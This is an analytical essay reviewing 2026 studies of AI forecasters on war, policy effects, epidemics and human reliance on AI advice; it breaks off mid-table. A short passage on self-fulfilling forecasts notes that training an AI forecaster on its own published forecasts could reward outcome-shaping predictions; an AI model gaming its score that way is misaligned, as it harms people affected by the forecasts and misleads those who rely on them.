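*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the war that began in February 2026. It used 42 questions with checkable outcomes, each tied to one of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each question, the models read news articles from before that moment. The set of articles grew from 158 to as many as would fit from a pool of 1,787.

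On 27 February, the day before the attack, the models gave direct American strikes on Iran an average probability of 81%. A system based on past deaths would struggle to give such a warning. But a huge military build-up was already in the news, and one of the articles cited a source who put the chance of military action at 90%. The models may have added little to what an attentive newspaper reader already knew.

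Their answers were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 gave strikes a 75% chance, then gave a 60% chance that the United States would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. It is hard to see how both could be likely, although the two events aren't exact opposites.

The models did best on economic consequences. After Qatar stopped producing natural gas, they correctly predicted higher prices and a search for other suppliers. They did worse on political decisions and on whether the war would spread. They did worst on whether Iran would abandon its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, to which they gave an average probability of about 82%. Iran had not done so by 18 March, the date of the paper. They correctly predicted that the use of nuclear weapons was very unlikely, at about 9%.

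| Subject of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and first strikes | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war to other countries | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.72 |

The score is one minus the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.50. Unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.58 by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%. Li and colleagues note that this helped models with a more assertive style, and do not treat the scores as a ranking.

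The choice of questions may also have made the models look better than they are. After the war had begun, the researchers selected the 11 moments because they had turned out to be turning points. Many questions were about whether things would get worse, in a week when they mostly did. A forecaster that always predicted escalation would have done well, but the study does not compare the models with such a baseline, with human forecasters or with market prices.

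Later news also reached at least one model. In an answer meant to date from before Iran retaliated on 28 February, Claude described Iranian strikes on American bases as having already happened. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. A news site had probably updated an article after its original date, a problem that also affects date-filtered searches. Claude then gave a 95% probability that Iran would retaliate. The other four models gave between 80% and 90%, and their published answers to this question show no obvious sign of the leak.

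The study suggests that 2026 models can use news to reason sensibly about a crisis already under way. It doesn't show that they can predict which of 200 countries will have the next crisis, or that they would beat VIEWS or CAST over a year. None of these studies tested an AI forecaster that searches for its own evidence and combines several runs.

ForecastBench could provide a better test. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some of its dataset questions use ACLED's figures. AI forecasters have matched superforecasters on dataset questions overall, but many of those questions are not about conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute could calculate a separate score for conflict from forecasts it has already collected, and compare it with the no-change rule's score.

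### RAND's forecast for Iran

In May 2026, during an uneasy truce, The Economist asked the think tank RAND for a forecast from its new AI system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting. The system gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) notes that this was higher than many experts would have said, and that the system had no access to classified intelligence. That may matter less than it seems, since the better forecasters in Tetlock's study were no more likely to have had such access.

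The outcome in Iran can't by itself show whether RAND's system was right to give the regime a 20% chance of falling. If an expert had said 5% and the regime survived, the expert's Brier score would be 0.0025 and the system's would be 0.04, where lower is better. Even if the true chance was exactly 20%, the expert would get the better score four times out of five.

The regime's survival would also be weak evidence for the expert, whose forecast put the chance of survival at 95%, compared with 80% in RAND's. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two forecasts should end up 54% confident in the expert's and 46% confident in RAND's. If the regime fell, confidence in RAND's forecast should rise to 80%. But a third forecaster who had put the chance of survival at 60% would then look better than RAND, even if that forecast had been reckless.

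A useful test needs many similar forecasts. Among 20 independent cases, we would expect about four regimes to fall if the risk was 20%, and one if it was 5%. As with coups, collecting enough cases could take years.

In the meantime, an analyst can check how RAND's system revises its forecast. If the risk was spread evenly over the rest of the year and the regime was still in place on 1 December, the forecast should have fallen from 20% to about 3%. Only new evidence of danger would justify keeping it at 20%.

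The question also needs a precise rule for what counts as replacement. Iran had already changed its supreme leader in March without changing its system of government. If the Revolutionary Guards took power but kept the constitution, reasonable judges might disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

### Errors in the data

Even with hundreds of outcomes, a conflict forecast is hard to check if the violence is hard to count. ACLED compiles its records from news reports, charities and governments, and Nemkova points out that it tends to record too few events where the media have less access. The true gap in attention between Myanmar and Israel may therefore be even larger than 224-fold.

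Steady under-reporting does little harm to a question about whether deaths will rise by 30%. If a database always records 40% of deaths, a rise from 100 to 150 will appear as a rise from 40 to 60, which is still 50%. Changes in reporting do more harm. If 100 people die every month, but journalists gain access to the area and the recorded share increases from 40% to 60%, the database will show an escalation that didn't happen. If deaths double to 200 while an internet shutdown cuts the recorded share from 40% to 20%, the database will show no change.

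A forecaster can learn these patterns and score well by predicting what the database will contain. Statistical systems can do this because they train on such records, and an AI forecaster can because it reads much of the same news as the database's staff. If the forecaster and the staff both miss a massacre in a remote province, a forecast of calm will count as correct.

Conflict databases also differ in what they count. VIEWS uses the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's figures for deaths in fighting that involves a government, while CAST uses ACLED's counts of several kinds of event. An attack by one militia on another would count in CAST but not in VIEWS' main forecast. Uppsala publishes provisional figures before its final ones, so a forecast's score can change when the final figures come out.

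Automating the classification of conflict events could add new errors. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well small language models classify events in Nigeria and Cameroon from ACLED's descriptions. Four general-purpose models agreed with ACLED's labels in 62% to 79% of cases. One, Gemma, labelled up to 18% of battles as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Two models that the researchers trained on African conflict data agreed with ACLED at least 94% of the time, but still treated government forces and other armed groups differently in similar situations.

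These results don't show that ACLED's current data contain the same errors, since its staff check records in several stages. Larger models might also do better. But if an agency used the same language model to classify events and to forecast them, the model's biases could appear in both the forecasts and the recorded outcomes, making the forecasts score better than they should.

Before anyone makes a forecast, a ministry can reduce these problems by naming the database and release that will be used to settle each question. It can score the same forecasts against a second database to see whether the ranking of forecasters changes. It can also ask about outcomes that are harder to miscount, such as whether the government still controls a particular city on a particular date.

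## Forecasting the effects of policy and events without precedent

A ministry that receives a warning of war or recession needs to know how the risk would change if the government acted differently. An ordinary forecast doesn't estimate this, because it already allows for whatever the government is likely to do.

The usual substitute is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability of a recession if parliament passes a stimulus bill. But even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can be misleading about the policy's effect.

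### How a harmless policy can appear to cause recessions

Suppose an economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The government adopts a policy 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% when it is strong. A recession follows 50% of the time in a weak economy and 10% of the time in a strong one, whatever the government does. The table shows what would happen on average in 100 such cases.

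| | Policy adopted | Policy not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 20 recessions in 40 cases | 5 recessions in 10 cases |
| Strong economy | 1 recession in 10 cases | 4 recessions in 40 cases |
| All cases | 21 in 50 (42%) | 9 in 50 (18%) |

The correct conditional forecasts are 42% with the policy and 18% without it, even though the policy has no effect. The forecasts differ because governments adopt the policy mostly when the economy is already in trouble. A forecaster who gave these two figures would be perfectly calibrated, so scoring the forecasts would never reveal that the policy doesn't cause the difference.

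A useful policy can also look worthless. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of recession from 50% to 20% in a weak economy and makes no difference in a strong one. Adopting it everywhere would halve the overall risk, from 30% to 15%. But the conditional forecasts would be 18% both with and without the policy, because governments adopt it more often when the economy is weak, and that exactly offsets its benefit.

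Conditional forecasts are still appropriate for people who only observe the policy. In the first example, an investor who knows nothing else about the economy should raise the estimated risk of recession to 42% after learning that the government has adopted the policy, but a minister deciding whether to adopt it should ignore that figure.

FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's AI forecaster, makes this distinction by recommending conditional forecasts for events outside the customer's control and a separate "decision" mode for choices such as how much to fund a project. The guide gives no evidence of the decision mode's accuracy. It also treats two nearly identical conditional forecasts as a sign that the condition has no bearing on the outcome. In the second example, that interpretation would lead a government to drop a policy that halves the risk of recession.

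AI forecasters may not be good even at ordinary conditional questions. Alexander reports that in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. He gives no figures, and his account is the main source for the test. He writes that the systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and wouldn't guess whether today's systems are better or worse at these questions than an average smart person.

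Developers have also tested their systems mainly on questions other than what would happen if a policy passed or an event occurred. Alur and colleagues evaluated the AIA Forecaster only on unconditional yes-or-no questions, and wrote that conditional forecasting would take significant further work. Conditional forecasts are slow to test because they can be scored only if the condition is met. If a system made one forecast about the effects of each of 100 bills, and each bill had a 10% chance of passing, only about ten of the forecasts could be scored.

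### Combining conditional forecasts into a causal one

People at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a way round the problem to Alexander. The forecaster asks about the policy separately for each set of background conditions, then averages the answers according to how likely each set is:

Risk if the government acts = sum of (chance of each set of conditions × risk under those conditions if the government acts)

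In the first recession example, this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The calculation for not acting also gives 30%, so the false effect disappears.

Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, more than any human team would work through. An AI forecaster could work through them all, but it would cost about $8,200 at the $8 Astral Codex Ten paid for a single forecast. According to Alexander, at least one company already does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

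The method works only if the list includes everything that affects both the government's decision and the outcome. Suppose the finance ministry knows whether the economy is weak, but the forecaster has only an indicator that is right 80% of the time. Adjusting for the indicator reduces the false effect from 24 percentage points to about 18, so most of the error remains even though the forecaster adjusted for the right factor.

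The forecaster must also leave out anything the policy itself changes, so the conditions should describe the situation before the decision. If a stimulus prevents recessions by raising business confidence, comparing only cases with equal confidence afterwards would hide its benefit.

Small errors matter more when forecasting a policy's effect than in an ordinary forecast, because the effect is estimated as the difference between two forecasts, one with the policy and one without. If each forecast has an independent error of about five percentage points, the difference will have an error of about seven. An error that size is tolerable if the policy changes a risk by 30 points, but too large for the estimate to be useful if the change is only three. FutureSearch produces both forecasts together, which should make the estimated difference more accurate if the same mistake affects both and cancels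 out.

In July, Astral Codex Ten proposed the simpler approach of telling the AI to answer the causal question even though nobody can grade the answer. The experts Alexander later consulted were not enthusiastic about that prompt. A good model might well understand the request, but a user could not tell whether it had answered correctly.

### Replaying history in Freeciv

Researchers can rerun a game's history without a particular policy, which nobody can do for a real country. Freeciv is an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled nations build cities, trade and fight. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing, play on and compare the results.

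*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen 30 to 210 turns later. In two pilot tests, the researchers altered the game by giving one nation 500 gold or making its government a republic. When told about the change, all nine models made forecasts that were closer on average to what happened in the altered game.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 in the ordinary game and 0.360 after the change of government. The second score is worse than it would have got by always saying 50%. In a placebo version, which used conditional wording but changed nothing, it scored 0.165, so the wording alone did not cause the worse score. The model may have underestimated how much a new government would alter the game. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and this one covered a single model.

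Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with eleven newer models. They made 11 kinds of changes to saved games, such as adding money, removing part of the map or making a nation more aggressive, and paired each with a placebo change that should have little or no effect. They scored the predicted effects with a measure called capture:

Capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

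A forecaster who always predicts no effect scores zero, and a model with larger errors than that scores below zero. For example, if a change adds two cities and a model predicts five, the model is off by three, while a prediction of no effect would be off by two. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b.

Most of the models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they often got its size badly wrong. They also adjusted their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones. Random variation in the game limits the best achievable score to about 0.39, but it can't explain scores below zero. A minister who relied on forecasts like these would often get correct advice about whether a policy helps, but unreliable advice about whether it helps enough to justify the cost.

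Skill at ordinary forecasting poorly predicted these results. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting quantities in unaltered games, but it ranked eighth at predicting the direction of an effect and second on capture. Li and colleagues also had four of the models advise an AI player. Compared with having the player review its own plans, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the player's score by 1.4 and 1.3 points. Advice from Kimi K3, which was better than either at ordinary forecasts, lowered the score by 0.7.

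The most encouraging result came from giving GPT-5.6 Sol analysis tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from hundreds of other games. Its capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it mostly stopped reacting to placebos. Its earlier errors seem to have come more from not knowing how the game works than from an inability to reason about it. Governments have no such manual for an economy, although research on a well-studied policy may partly serve as one.

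Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast. This is a reasonable starting guess, but Freeciv's rules never change and simple programs control its nations, whereas people adapt to a policy and look for ways around it. The results are a good reason to doubt an untested causal forecast, but a ministry can't use them to estimate the size of that forecast's error.

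A similar gap appears in records from real shops. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) tested forecasting models built for numerical data and found that those which predicted sales accurately did not reliably predict how sales respond to a price change. For some of the models, extra context improved the sales forecasts but not the estimated effect of price. This could happen if, for example, a shop raises ice cream prices in hot weather, so that high prices accompany high sales. A model can use that pattern to forecast sales very well, but wrongly predict that charging more in winter would increase them.

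### Predicting the results of policy trials

A prediction of a randomised trial's result is a causal forecast that can be scored against a real outcome. If governments in the recession example had decided by coin toss whether to adopt the policy, recessions would have followed in 30% of cases whether or not they adopted it. The coin toss would have broken the link between the policy and the state of the economy.

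An early test used survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. Across 476 effects from 70 experiments, the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not public before GPT-4's training cutoff, so leakage is unlikely to explain it. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error, since a forecaster who predicted double the real size of every effect would still have a perfect correlation.

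*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well newer models predict the sizes of effects. Economists often publish a plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave six models without web access the plans for 36 studies and asked them to forecast the results. To compare outcomes as different as income and school attendance, Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ on each outcome.

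The table shows the average squared error on 862 results from 21 papers that came out from May 2026 onwards. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 (knowledge cutoff September 2024) | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (training data to August 2025) | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra (knowledge cutoff April 2026) | 0.021 |

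GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for the average of the other papers. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials, which no forecaster could predict.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models gave ranges that contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and the models gave wider ranges for results that proved harder to predict. A funder could use the width of these ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

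Leakage probably explains little of the result, though it is a serious concern because economists often present results at seminars long before they publish them. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and excluded papers that had any. The models did not report recalling results from the remaining papers, but this is weak evidence because models often fail to report facts they learned in training. More reassuringly, the forecasts still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had predicted best. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended at least eight months before these papers came out, also did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra.

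It is less certain how far the result applies to other policies. Vivalt began with 14,103 possible questions and could use only 1,459, mostly because the papers did not report a matching result. Studies with detailed plans may be easier to predict than others. The comparison also included no human experts, so it doesn't show that a ministry would do better with an AI forecaster than with an economist who knows the subject.

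Most of the studies were randomised trials, and a policy can have different effects in a trial than it has nationally. A job-training scheme for 1,000 people may help them find work without affecting anyone else. If a government trains a million people, they will compete for the same jobs and wages may fall. A forecaster could predict the trial correctly and still be wrong about the national scheme.

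Models predict economic trials well but changes to a Freeciv game badly. This is probably because their training text includes hundreds of earlier trials of cash transfers, school programmes and similar policies, but little about Freeciv, especially the version that Li and colleagues modified for their test. If so, AI forecasts of policy effects deserve the most trust when a policy resembles many that researchers have already tested, and much less when a government is trying something new.

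### When growth stops

Events without precedent are also hard to forecast, because a forecaster has to judge whether a trend will continue, and past data may contain no example of it ending. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) identifies a type of problem on which more capable models do worse.

Researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew at an accelerating rate until a public health measure brought them down. AI models saw only the rising phase, as unlabelled numbers, and forecast a range of values. Models with higher scores on a general index of AI capability tended to make worse forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.62). They were better at recognising the accelerating growth, but extended it much too far. When the series rose in a straight line before falling, the more capable models made better forecasts (+0.61).

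The same pattern appeared with real data on Covid-19, American house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. The researchers chose those series because the growth had ended, which penalises anyone who expects growth to continue. The measles results are more convincing because they cover all 1,339 usable state epidemics from 1928 to 1962. For measles, more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

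Knowing the subject did not always help. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. Naming the country and start date made the more capable models better at forecasting Covid-19, but they may have remembered what happened.

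Merrill and colleagues mostly limited the models' reasoning and gave them no search tools, so a complete AI forecaster might do better. But most tests of AI forecasters would miss the problem, because they use yes-or-no questions. Suppose one model forecasts that an epidemic will reach 10,000 cases and another forecasts ten million. Both may give a 95% chance that cases will exceed 1,000 and get the same score, although a hospital would plan very differently for the two forecasts. A health ministry should ask for a range of values, and ask directly how likely growth is to stop within the period.

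### What forecasts of AI progress show

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI by expecting too little growth. In summer 2026, for example, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

One such miss proves little about calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. People also remember the surprising forecast and forget the other 19. As with RAND's forecast for Iran, the outcome is more informative if a rival forecaster gave a different probability beforehand.

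A run of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence than a single miss if the events are independent. Suppose forecasters give ten independent events a 10% chance each and six happen. Bad luck is a very poor explanation, because if the forecasts were right, six or more would happen only about once in 7,000 times. Advances in AI, however, are not independent. One unexpectedly good training method could lead to all six within months, and the six misses would then be little more evidence than one.

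Misses in separate years are better evidence, because forecasters had time to learn from each one. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If each year's forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, four underestimates in a row would happen one time in 16. A fair check would cover every forecast made at a given time, since a list of failures leaves out the forecasts that were right or too high.

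The Forecasting Research Institute's own projections of when AI would match superforecasters missed in both directions. AI matched them overall four months earlier than Bastani and colleagues had projected in October 2025. At that time, the statistician Nate Silver expected parity to take 10–15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Bastani and colleagues had also projected parity on market questions for March 2026, but superforecasters still led on those in April. Both results were well within the projections' wide margins of error.

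People who correctly expected rapid progress in AI may not be good at forecasting other things. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some forecasters did well on AI capabilities by taking trends on graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, but did worse on politics and culture. Nardo's main example is a set of predictions called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into AI agents but was mostly wrong about politics.

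Forecasters have extrapolated trends too little in AI and too far in epidemics. Raising every forecast of rapid change because of the Riemann hypothesis would make the epidemic forecasts even worse. Any correction should be based on past errors on the same kind of question.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Harford warns that people often make predictions to shape the future. He quotes the author Carissa Véliz, who says that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them go there. A forecast can also change events when nobody intends it to.

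Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if depositors stay calm. They ignore any published forecast below 20%, but a higher one makes them all try to withdraw their money, which raises the chance of failure to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate once published, so a forecaster could cause a sound bank to fail by publishing 99% and still have a perfectly calibrated record.

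Scoring can even reward this, because the forecast of 99% has a better expected Brier score (0.0099) than the forecast of 5% (0.0475). The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If a company trained an AI forecaster on the results of its own published forecasts, the training could favour forecasts that make events more predictable, even if nobody intended it.

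A correct warning can look wrong if people act on it. Suppose an aid agency receives 100 forecasts that each give a region a 40% chance of famine, and all are correct if nobody intervenes. The agency sends food to every region, which reduces the risk to 10%, so about 10 famines follow instead of 40. The forecasts helped prevent about 30 famines, but they now look four times too high. A forecaster who had said 10% would score better on the same outcomes, although the agency might not have sent food in response to that forecast.

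The agency could then make a serious mistake by correcting the forecasts downwards to match the record. The next warning would put the risk at 10%, the agency might send nothing, and the risk would return to 40%.

To avoid this, the agency should record what it did after each forecast. It can also ask for two forecasts, one with the planned aid and one without. Scoring each forecast only where its condition came true brings back the problem in the recession example, because the agency will send food mainly to the regions most at risk. A fixed rule can help, such as sending food whenever the forecast without aid is at least 30%. Regions at 29% and 31% should then be very similar, except that only those at 31% get food. Comparing them shows what the aid achieved, and outcomes in the regions just below 30% show whether forecasts of about 29% are accurate without aid.

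Few agencies will have enough cases near the line to get a precise answer. They can learn more quickly by also scoring the parts of a forecast that aid can't change, such as rainfall or the size of the harvest. A regulator can keep forecasts about a bank confidential and score them later, but they will still affect the outcome if the regulator acts on them.

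## How much weight to give a forecast, and how to prevent overreliance

Imagine an embassy deciding whether to send its staff home before a possible coup. Leaving would cost 10 units in flights, lost work and offence to the host government, and staying through a coup would cost 100. If leaving avoids that whole loss, the embassy should go when the probability of a coup is above this threshold:

Threshold = cost of acting ÷ loss prevented = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

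If the probability of a coup is 15%, staying has an expected cost of 15, while leaving costs 10. The threshold depends on the decision, so the same forecast can justify one action and not another. Updating the staff's emergency contacts might cost 0.1 and save 10 in a coup, so it is worth doing at any probability above 1%. If leaving prevented only half of the loss, the threshold for leaving would double from 10% to 20%. The embassy therefore also needs to estimate how much of the loss its action would prevent, but AI forecasters have a weaker record on causal questions like this.

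### Combining the forecast with the base rate

Now suppose an AI forecaster puts the risk of a coup at 20%, while the base rate for similar countries is 5%. Averaging the log-odds of the two figures with equal weights gives 10.3%, so the embassy should leave. Giving the AI forecast a weight of 0.4 and the base rate 0.6 gives 8.9%, so the embassy should stay. The decision changes when the AI forecast's weight is about 0.48, and the right weight depends on how well the forecaster has done on similar questions.

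The decision also depends on how the embassy averages the two figures. With a weight of 0.4, an ordinary average gives 11%, and the embassy should leave after all. An ordinary average is appropriate if the embassy is 40% confident that 20% is the right figure and 60% confident that 5% is. Averaging the log-odds is appropriate if the weight comes from a regression on past forecasts, like the one described earlier for market prices. The embassy should choose the method and the weight before it sees the forecast, so that staff who want to stay can't pick whichever calculation supports staying.

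A track record will seldom be precise enough to distinguish a weight of 0.4 from one of 0.5. When the AIA Forecaster's developers estimated the best weight to give it alongside heavily traded markets, 1,610 questions gave an interval from 0.12 to 0.47. Small errors near the threshold do little harm. If the embassy leaves when the true risk is 8.9%, it loses 10 to avoid an expected loss of 8.9. Larger errors matter much more. Staying when the true risk is 20% raises the expected loss by 10, and leaving when it is 5% raises it by 5. Finding out whether the forecaster has any skill on coups is therefore more important than refining the weight.

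A sophisticated design is a poor reason to give a forecast more weight. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in a forecasting tournament. These builders often added complexity that did not improve performance, and they tested their bots piecemeal. If prize-winners often can't tell which parts of their systems help, a buyer is unlikely to be able to tell from a product description.

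### Actions that work under several forecasts

The embassy may not have to choose between the two figures. Suppose sending families home and reserving seats on a charter flight would cost 3 and reduce the loss in a coup from 100 to 40. The table shows the expected cost of each action.

| Action | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 20% | Largest excess over the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
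| Send families home | 5 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Leave | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Sending families home has an expected loss at most one unit higher than the best action's for any probability between the base rate and the AI forecast. The embassy can therefore choose it without deciding how much to trust the AI. An action like this is most useful when the plausible probabilities fall on both sides of the threshold and the forecaster has no track record on similar questions.

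A compromise isn't always a good choice, though. If sending families home cost 8 instead of 3, it would not be the best action at any level of risk. Officials may still like it because it feels moderate, so they should do the calculation before choosing it.

Waiting can also be better than acting on an uncertain forecast. Suppose the combined forecast of a coup is 10%, and news about soldiers' pay next week has a 20% chance of raising it to 26% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 6%. If the embassy must decide now, staying and leaving each have an expected loss of 10. If it waits, it will leave if the forecast rises and stay if it falls, for an expected loss of 6.8 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6). This works only if a coup is very unlikely within the week and staff can still get out afterwards.

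### What the embassy would do without the AI

An AI forecaster with no track record on coups may still be worth using, because the usual alternative is the opinion of an ambassador or desk officer who has no track record on them either. The experts in Tetlock's study did slightly worse on average than a rule that extrapolated the present. An expert may know things that the AI can't find, such as what a general said at dinner, but it would be unfair to require proof of accuracy from the AI and not from the expert.

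Ignoring a useful forecast can be expensive, even if the forecaster scores barely better than the base rate. In the earlier coup example, the base rate was 2%, and the skilled forecaster correctly gave a tenth of country-years an 11% risk and the rest 1%. If precautions cost 5 and prevent a loss of 100, they are worth taking when the risk is above 5%.

| Policy, per 100 country-years | Cost of precautions | Expected losses from coups | Total |
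|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the base rate and never act | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Act on the skilled forecaster's ten warnings | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Act on ten random warnings | 50 | 180 | 230 |

A ministry loses 60 if it ignores the skilled forecaster and 30 if it follows a useless one. If those are the only two possibilities, it should follow the warnings when it thinks the forecaster has more than a one-in-three chance of being skilled. Waiting about 16 years to prove the skill with Brier scores would lose the ministry far more than it saved.

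Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have contributed to military disasters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by a Patriot missile battery's automated identification system contributed to three deaths. The military's established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

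Ignoring a correct warning is a mistake that may attract too little attention. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An official who ignores a correct warning may therefore be blamed less than one who acts on a false alarm.

### How far people follow AI advice

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers in an online game. Players forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant, received a suggested figure, and then gave a final forecast. The researchers measured the weight players gave the suggestion by how far they moved towards it. If a player's first forecast was 100 and the suggestion was 200, a final forecast of 165 would mean a weight of 0.65.

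| Described source of the advice | Weight (95% interval) | Weight by a second method |
|---|---|---|
| The city's own AI system | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| A personal AI assistant | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| A human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The table doesn't clearly show whether people trust an official AI system more than an expert. The AI system scores higher in the first column, but the intervals overlap heavily and the second method reverses the order. The second method averages the share of the distance to the advice that each player moved, while the first gives more influence to rounds where the player and the advice were far apart. Each source also came with different tasks, in a fixed order, so the tasks could explain the differences. The researchers wrote all the advice in advance, and none came from a real AI system or expert.

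The study does show that people moved a substantial part of the way toward the advice, and that this helped them. Their average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 in the part of the game that the table covers. But the same habit could mislead an embassy. If officials started at the base rate of 5% and saw an AI forecast of 20%, any of the six weights in the table would take them past 10%, and they would leave the country whether or not the AI had any skill at forecasting coups.

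An older paper, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), tested the effect of deliberately poor advice. The researchers asked 991 people for six numerical forecasts, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea the next month. Some participants could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

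Average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one. The bad assistant's surprising advantage depended on a question about Bitcoin's computing power, which many participants seem to have misunderstood. Without that question, error was 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the bad one, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data. Every group had some AI, so the study also can't show how much either assistant helped compared with working alone.

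The bad assistant did more harm to the group's combined forecast. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the error of the median forecast was 0.28 for people with the bad assistant, 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for people with the good one. An assistant can improve most individual forecasts and still make the median worse. If the right answer is 100 and three people guess 20, 100 and 300, their average error is 93, but their median is exactly right. If an assistant persuades all three to say 150, their average error falls to 50, but the median is also wrong by 50. A ministry that collects forecasts from twenty analysts who all consulted the same AI faces this risk.

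### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions about long texts, science, logic puzzles and suspicious behaviour by AI assistants. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. The study didn't involve forecasting, but how often people follow wrong suggestions matters for forecasts too.

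A person's approval was therefore weak evidence that the model was right. The model was right on 38% of these questions, and on about 43% of the occasions when someone adopted its suggestion. If ministry officials are no better at judging forecasts, having one of them sign off on an AI forecast will do little to catch errors. They might do better than the participants, who were ordinary people recruited online. But a forecast is harder to check than an answer about a text, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

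How much people rely on AI may also depend on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so a lower rate of switching could reflect stubbornness or good judgement.

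In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier sample, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
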